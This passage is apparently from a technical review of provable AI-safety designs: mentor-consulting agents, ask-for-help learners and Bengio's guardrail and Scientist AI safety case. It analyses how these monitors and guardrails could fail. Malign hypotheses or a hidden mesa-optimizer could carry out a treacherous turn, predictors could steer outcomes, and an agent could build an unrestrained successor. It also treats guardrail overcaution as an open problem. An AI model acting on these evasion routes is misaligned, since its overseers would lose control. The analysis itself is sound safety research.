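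L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, the agent never causes the event E by its own choice until a mentor has caused it. If L is 1,000 times larger than this, mentors have to cause E at least 36 times before the agent can.

This guarantee does not depend on the malign-to-true ratio, because the weight of a malign hypothesis's cautious twins grows in proportion to its own. The required L also does not depend on how complicated the true environment is. This is a clear improvement on the pessimistic agent of 2020, whose shortlist had to leave out less weight as the true model became longer. A malign hypothesis could still mislead the agent about the results of familiar actions, or cause an event too complicated for the chosen L.

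### How often the mentors have to act

The expected number of steps on which the first rule calls a mentor is at most

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. This limit covers the agent's entire future, so these calls eventually become rare. It can still be very large. Suppose E takes 20 bits to describe, C is zero, γ is 0.99 and the true environment takes 1,000 bits. The limit is then about 73 billion steps, and each extra bit in the description of E doubles it.

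The random calls never stop, but they take up a shrinking share of the agent's time. With γ at 0.99, under the second rule alone, mentors control about 70% of steps around step one million, 26% around one billion and 4% around one trillion.

Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor on almost every step. The sum of its squared shortfalls over T steps grows roughly as T^(2/3). In the example above, with a single mentor, this bound is uninformative until the agent has run for more than 10^46 steps. The bound also compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current situation. An agent that had already ruined everything would satisfy it, because the mentor could then do no better, so only the separate safety result counts against such an agent.

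The mentors must never cause the events the designer fears, even after taking over in the middle of another policy's plan. They don't have to recognise every dangerous action, as long as they can choose a safe one. If the mentors are short programs, a large enough L also prevents the agent from taking any action that none of them would take. For a human mentor, L would have to grow exponentially with the length of a program that reproduces that person's behaviour.

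Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that nobody can compute this agent's choices exactly and that it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. The agent might also build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

### Asking for help without a prior

Both guarantees require the prior to give the truth some weight. Plaut and colleagues instead assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class, and they rely on similarity between situations. Their learner tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. This is a much harsher standard than the average, because a learner that is 99.9% safe on each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

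The similarity assumption, called local generalization, is that if the mentor would choose some action in one situation, then taking that action in another situation at distance D is at most λD less safe than doing what the mentor would do there. The constant λ is the same everywhere, and the learner doesn't need its value.

Similarity alone is not enough. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues represent situations as numbers between 0 and 1 and divide that range into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and the safe action in one section gives no clue about the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and only 1,000 questions to the mentor, with λ equal to 1. The learner has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. Each step with the wrong action reduces the chance of survival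 by only about 1 in 40,000 on average, but the learner's chance of surviving every step is roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly survive.

The learner can avoid this if the class of policies is simple enough to learn. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm and trains it by asking the mentor what to do at random moments. Before taking an action the algorithm recommends, the learner checks whether the mentor has ever chosen that action in a situation within distance ε of the present one. If not, it asks the mentor. Each mistake then adds at most λε to the risk, even if the algorithm recommends the worst action that passes the check. The simplicity of the class limits the number of mistakes, so the total added risk is at most that limit times λε.

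*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* shows that the same limit on risk also bounds lost reward. If the agent's actions have a total chance R of diverting it from where the mentor's actions would have led, it loses at most about R in expected reward on each later step. The total loss over T steps is at most (T + 1)R, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero if R does. This comparison runs the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point, so, unlike the test for Golden Handcuffs, it counts the reward an agent loses by ruining its own prospects early.

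The bounds on the share of steps with a question and on the total added risk depend heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, both bounds shrink as T^(−1/(2n+2)).

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, over 100 million steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 43% |
| 100 | 91% |

Kosoy's delegating learner avoids this drawback because it has only finitely many states and could in principle ask its advisor about each one. It can also outperform its advisor, whereas the results of Plaut and colleagues only guarantee performance close to the mentor's.

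These designs assume less about the mentor's conduct than the others do. The mentor can be mediocre or even dangerous, although the learner may then be just as dangerous. But the mentor must always give the same answer in the same situation, and the learner must know a learnable class of rules that includes the mentor's.

The learner also needs a perfect measure of how far a new situation is from familiar ones, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is a major open problem. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray normally carries about the same risk as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the two spots would still be nearly identical by a measure based on size alone, so the learner would not ask for help.

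## 2024–2026: Bounding the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor

Unlike an agent that asks a mentor for help, a guardrail needs only a predictor. It checks each action that an AI system proposes and blocks those with too high a risk of harm. The predictor has to be trustworthy, but the system proposing the actions doesn't. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has worked with colleagues on two guarantees for such a predictor. One bounds the true risk of an action, given the exact posterior weights of all hypotheses. The other bounds the chance that training a neural network to approximate the posterior produces a dangerous predictor.

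### The most cautious plausible hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a committee of wise people. Each member has a different theory of the world that fits all the evidence, and one unidentified member is right. A majority vote fails if the others outnumber that member. But the highest risk estimate on the committee is at least as high as the true risk, so the committee can safely allow any action that its most worried member accepts.

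The mathematical version replaces the committee with the imitator's top set, the hypotheses whose posterior weight is high enough under the threshold α. Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm from any hypothesis in the top set.

This follows directly from the 2021 result that the true hypothesis probably stays in the top set forever. As with the imitator, any one hypothesis in the set can block an action regardless of the others, so a malign hypothesis that predicts a harmful action is safe makes no difference while the true hypothesis is in the set.

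A method that needs less computation looks for the single hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. Dividing that product by δw also gives a valid upper limit on the risk, but the limit is often too high to be useful. Suppose w is 1/1,000, δ is 1%, and a hypothesis with half the posterior weight predicts a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. The limit is then at least 50, which adds no information because a probability can't exceed 1.

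The method that needs less computation works better if the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The true hypothesis eventually has more weight than any other, so any hypothesis with a larger product of weight and harm probability must assign harm at least as high a probability as the true hypothesis does. But this assumption rules out the treacherous turn, in which a hypothesis predicts correctly for a while and then changes.

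Malign hypotheses can also raise false alarms. When one raises a false alarm in the imitator, the demonstrator's answer counts as evidence against that hypothesis. A guardrail, however, blocks the action, so nobody learns what the action would have done, and the hypothesis may keep its weight and make the guardrail block similar actions forever. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

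They tested the guardrail in a game with 10 possible actions and 1,024 hypotheses about the rewards. The agent prefers high rewards, but a reward above a certain limit causes an explosion that ends the game. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent survived but earned little. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the ordinary Bayesian mixture. For 95% confidence in this game, the theorem requires α to be below about 1/20,000, at the cautious end of the range.

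Nobody can compute the top set, or even the posterior, for a model of the whole world. Bengio and colleagues expected to use neural networks to estimate the quantities they needed, but a network can make errors that the theorem doesn't cover.

### A network trained to match the posterior

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a formal safety case for Scientist AI, a design that Bengio founded this nonprofit to develop. The safety case itself is in a paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its subject is a network Q that takes a statement y and a context x, and gives the probability that y is true. The target for this probability is the Bayesian posterior

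P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n),

where D_n is a fixed set of n observations and P₀ is a prior over causal models of the world. These models are the hypotheses, and shorter ones get more prior weight. The training loss J is zero if Q matches P_n on every question and positive otherwise. Gradient descent still produces only one network, but the aim is for that network to output the average over all the hypotheses, so it doesn't have to be one of them.

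Scientist AI's training data distinguish "x" from "someone claimed x". A network trained on ordinary text learns what people would write, including their mistakes and lies, and perhaps also picks up their wish to survive. In Scientist AI's data, a web page that denies the Earth is round becomes a true record that a particular group made this false claim in a particular year. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven results appear as plain facts.

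When a record contains a claim x, training must include "x is true" among the possible explanations for the record. The network therefore has to estimate the probability that x is true, even on subjects where the data contain only opinions. Users can then ask whether x is true, not just what a person would say about it.

This works only if plain statements keep their ordinary meaning. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) conceded that he could not completely rule out the meaning of unobserved statements drifting during training. The 2026 paper argues that a drifted meaning would fit the data less well, because the same words also appear in measurements, translations and contradictions. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption to test.

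Separating claims from facts makes the network less likely to imitate human goals. It doesn't exclude malign hypotheses, which can predict both kinds of record correctly until a wrong prediction would serve their own goals.

### Training with no stake in the outcome

A predictor could also learn to make its predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a Brazil player at the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then deliberately plays badly. To avoid rewarding this, Bengio and colleagues require that nothing in training depend on what a predictor's answers would cause. This applies to the loss, the updates and the choice of which version to keep. The network may learn to predict the effects of its own answers, but training can't favour it for those effects, even good ones.

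Their example is a number z that moves up or down by 1 at each step. The probability of moving up equals the published forecast, except that it can't go below 1/4 or above 3/4. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor could steer z to 5 by forecasting 3/4 when z is below 5 and 1/4 when z is above 5.

Consequence-invariance, the formal version of the requirement, uses a symmetry. Swapping up and down throughout the future produces a mirror-image world that is equally likely under the prior. An invariant predictor must give mirror-image answers in mirror-image situations, so if it pushes z up at −3, it must push z down at 3. Steering z to 5 would require pushing it up at both −3 and 3, so no invariant predictor can do it.

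Bengio and colleagues point out that the symmetry still permits steering towards zero, since pushing up at −3 and pushing down at 3 are mirror images. They add that the protection depends on how many symmetries turn the outcome in question into a different one that the predictor's questions can describe, but they don't analyse this. Losing control of an AI system has no obvious, equally likely mirror image, so the example offers little reassurance about the most serious harms.

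Although the posterior P_n is always invariant, a partly trained network with lopsided errors is not. The paper therefore requires only that the training procedure be invariant, meaning that it treats a predictor and its mirror image alike.

### What counts as dangerous

The designers describe a harmful event H in ordinary language, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before releasing an answer, the system uses Q to estimate how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of H compared with giving no answer. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), also written logit p. If the estimated increase reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer.

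A predictor is dangerous if using it with this guardrail, over the whole deployment, still raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe:

logit P_n(H | guarded Q in use) − logit P_n(H | no answers) > A_safe.

For example, suppose P_n gives H a probability of one in a million if the system never answers, and A_safe is 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. A predictor is then dangerous if using it raises that probability above about 1 in 100,000. Both probabilities come from P_n, because nobody knows the true ones.

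### The theorem and its proof

Training starts from random parameters, and chance also affects its later steps, so it could end with any of many predictors. Bengio and colleagues divide the possible values of the loss J into narrow bands. Predictors in the same band are about equally far from P_n overall, but they may err on different questions. The theorem uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at the start of training.
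- C_bad is the largest factor by which training ever multiplies the dangerous share of a band.

Theorem 5.26 states that the probability of having a dangerous predictor, at any step of training, is at most

C_bad · R_shell.

To prove it, let D be the set of dangerous predictors and Pr_t the probability at step t. Adding up over all bands B gives

Pr_t(D) = Σ Pr_t(D | B) · Pr_t(B) ≤ Σ C_bad · R_shell · Pr_t(B) = C_bad · R_shell.

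The inequality follows from applying the definitions of the two quantities to each band, and the last step holds because the bands' probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the dangerous share starts at one in a billion among high-loss predictors and one in a trillion among low-loss ones. R_shell is then one in a billion. If training multiplies each share by at most 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor never exceeds one in a million. This bound holds even if training moves almost all the probability from high-loss predictors to low-loss ones.

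The proof is short because the definitions already contain most of the argument. If there are finitely many bands, and training can't reach predictors that were impossible at the start, some finite C_bad always exists. The theorem therefore holds even for a procedure that always produces dangerous predictors, but C_bad · R_shell is then at least 1 and the bound is useless. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C_bad nor R_shell is directly computable in practice. LawZero writes that its training "does not produce a schemer", but the theorem supports that statement only if C_bad · R_shell is small.

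### How rare dangerous predictors are

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the 2025 talk, Bengio used Go as an analogy. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs 100 such moves, random play wins with probability 10^(−200).

The 2026 paper applies the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The guardrail causes severe harm only if it approves 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, then a fraction 10^(−20000) of them make all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues present this as an illustration and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

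In a real network, however, the same parameters produce every answer, so a single mesa-optimizer with a harmful goal could cause all 10,000 errors. If one network in a billion contained such an optimizer, the dangerous share would be 10^(−9) instead of 10^(−20000).

The common cause could be a simple error rather than an agent. For example, a network might be accurate except that its harm estimates ignore whether the system releases the answer. Its estimates would then be the same for answering and staying silent, so the guardrail would never block anything. This mistake might add little to the loss, because releasing most answers hardly changes the risk. The paper requires training to give some minimum weight to questions about harm, which would increase the loss from this mistake but might not rule it out.

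Bengio and colleagues reply that, whatever causes the errors, they have to form a pattern that keeps the harmful plan going, and such patterns are rare among predictors with the same loss. The system also has an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements, like the steps of an argument, for Q to evaluate. A hidden planner would have to reveal itself in these explanations or make coordinated errors that increase the loss.

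This reply counts patterns of answers, but R_shell depends on how often networks produce each pattern. If a simple mechanism generates a harmful pattern, that pattern may be fairly common even though it is one of an astronomical number of possibilities.

An appendix develops the argument geometrically, treating a predictor's errors as an arrow of fixed length in d dimensions, m of which are harmful. The predictor is dangerous if too much of the arrow's squared length lies in the harmful dimensions. If all directions are equally likely, the harmful share averages m/d and is very rarely much larger. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 harmful ones, the chance that the share reaches a tenth is below 10^(−154).

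The formula in the appendix puts the chance of danger even lower, but it is wrong because it reverses the two arguments of a KL divergence. When 2 of 100 dimensions are harmful, it gives an upper bound of about 2 × 10^(−28) on the chance that the harmful share is at least half, but the exact chance is 2^(−49), or about 2 × 10^(−15). The corrected bound still shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows with the harmful proportion fixed, so the error doesn't undermine the general argument.

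A bigger problem is deciding how many dimensions to count. With 200 dimensions, 2 of them harmful, the average harmful share is 1%, the same as with 10,000 dimensions and 100 harmful ones. But the chance that the share reaches 10% rises to about 1 in 34,000. If a few common causes account for most of a network's errors, the smaller number of dimensions may be more realistic, even if the network can answer many questions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can fail if the harmful errors line up with changes that hardly affect the loss.

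### What a random network would have to be like

In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialised network could do only by incredible luck. He added that not much evil can come from such a network.

This comparison is misleading because R_shell also covers the low-loss bands, which random networks almost never reach. A network in these bands would predict the world extremely well, and the harmlessness of ordinary random networks is no evidence about how it would behave. For these bands, R_shell is the share of well-predicting networks that are dangerous, with each network weighted by how likely random initialisation is to produce it. That share depends on the network's implicit prior, so the theorem still relies on the disputed question of how much weight malign hypotheses get.

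The paper's predictor starts from random parameters rather than from an existing language model. In the interview, Bengio expected early demonstrations to use fine-tuning or small models. A fine-tuned model would begin with whatever goals it had already acquired from imitating people, so its initial dangerous share could be much larger. Bengio accepted that the mathematics probably won't apply to the first rough systems, because they won't satisfy all the conditions, but he thought the systems would probably be fine as guardrails.

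### How strongly training could favour them

C_bad measures how much training favours dangerous predictors over harmless ones with a similar loss. Bengio and colleagues expect it to be small because training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause. Training would favour dangerous predictors only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something that affects training, such as gradient size. The researchers suggest comparing networks with similar losses to see whether such features predict which ones behave dangerously in tests.

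But training can favour dangerous predictors without rewarding harm. The symmetry requirement makes training treat a predictor and its mirror image alike. If no symmetry turns a dangerous predictor into a harmless one, training might favour the dangerous one by a large factor, for instance because gradient descent finds it more easily. The German backdoor appeared under one update rule but not another, which shows that the choice of update rule can affect what a network learns.

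If R_shell were really 10^(−20000), the size of C_bad would hardly matter, since even a C_bad of 10^19990 would leave a chance of 1 in 10 billion. But with an R_shell of 10^(−9), a C_bad of a million allows a chance of 1 in 1,000.

In the interview, Bengio named adding noise to gradient descent as one of the properties that make the guarantee possible. The paper suggests only that noise may reduce any concentration on dangerous predictors, and leaves its effect on C_bad to future research.

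### When the target itself is malign

Even if training matched P_n perfectly, a malign hypothesis could control the answers if it dominated the posterior. Suppose the true hypothesis predicts that releasing an answer will cause H, while a malign hypothesis predicts that it won't. If the true hypothesis has 0.1% of the posterior weight, the risk under P_n is about 1 in 1,000. Compared with a normal risk of one in a million, this raises the log-odds by about 6.9, which should be enough to trigger the guardrail. But if the malign hypothesis has 2^100 times the weight of the true one, the true hypothesis adds less than 10^(−30) to the estimated risk, and the system releases the answer.

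A network that matches P_n exactly would then have zero loss and would not count as dangerous, even though it would help carry out the treacherous turn. The 2024 guardrail would block the answer in both cases if α were low enough to keep the true hypothesis in the top set. The 2026 guardrail has no such veto because it relies on the average over all hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2024 that the top set is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

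The guarantee in the 2026 paper is relative to P_n and requires a neutral prior and neutral data. Bengio and colleagues also argue that P_n can describe malicious agents without being one. If an explanation involving a hidden agent became dominant, people could discover it by asking the predictor to explain the data. A posterior that correctly modelled such an agent would also predict that the agent would do harm, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

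This reply works against a villain inside the predicted world, such as a hacker who poisoned some of the data. It is weaker against Christiano's civilisations, whose hypothesis predicts whatever they choose to write. They could write that a harmful answer is safe, and P_n would then assign harm a low probability. Asking the predictor where its data come from might expose them, but their hypothesis would also influence that answer.

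Bengio and colleagues also expect that mechanisms that could support a harmful plan occupy only a small part of a broad prior. Under a simplicity prior, however, a few short hypotheses can outweigh a vast number of others. They also require every future event to follow the same causal mechanism as some past event. This excludes hypotheses whose laws change on a certain date, but unchanging laws can still produce an agent that waits for the right time to act.

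### Misuse and agents

The theorem covers only harm that originates in the predictor. It doesn't address people who use accurate predictions to do harm, or agents that developers build on top of the predictor, for example by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal. In the interview, Bengio said he was extending the mathematics to agents trained together with their guardrails, so that the agents would not learn to exploit the guardrails' mistakes.

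*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum essay about the wider proposal, argues that Scientist AI would have the same kinds of alignment failure as agents. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that critics also doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter.

### Safety in the limit, and how to test the claim

For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result that depends on neither C_bad nor R_shell. As computing power grows, Q approaches P_n, so the risk from using Q approaches the risk from using P_n. If the risk from using P_n is within A_safe, the system is safe in the limit.

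The result assumes that P_n is safe to use over a whole deployment, which doesn't follow from checking each answer separately. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of H by 0.01 and the effects added up, together they would multiply the odds by about 22,000.

The limit also doesn't establish how much training is enough. At any finite stage of training, the paper's accuracy argument concerns the share of questions on which Q is badly wrong, not which questions those are. A network overconfident on one question in a million would give about 1,000 overconfident answers to a billion questions. As with the classical error bound, nothing prevents these errors from occurring when they do the most harm.

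Bengio and colleagues also propose a test that could refute the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would sample networks at random initialisation and after training, sort them by loss, and search narrow bands of loss for dangerous predictors. Finding many in one band would count against the claim.

Failing to find any dangerous predictors would prove much less. If 1,000 randomly chosen networks from a band were all harmless, the dangerous share could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the share is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion harmless networks. Researchers would also have to recognise a dangerous predictor that behaves normally until it meets a trigger. The exact definition of danger also depends on P_n, which they can't compute.

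Low-loss bands are especially hard to test because random initialisation almost never reaches them, and measurements on trained networks reflect both C_bad and the initial share. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics for estimating how common rare states are. They accept that such experiments can refute the claim that R_shell is small but can't prove it without a further argument about how networks err.
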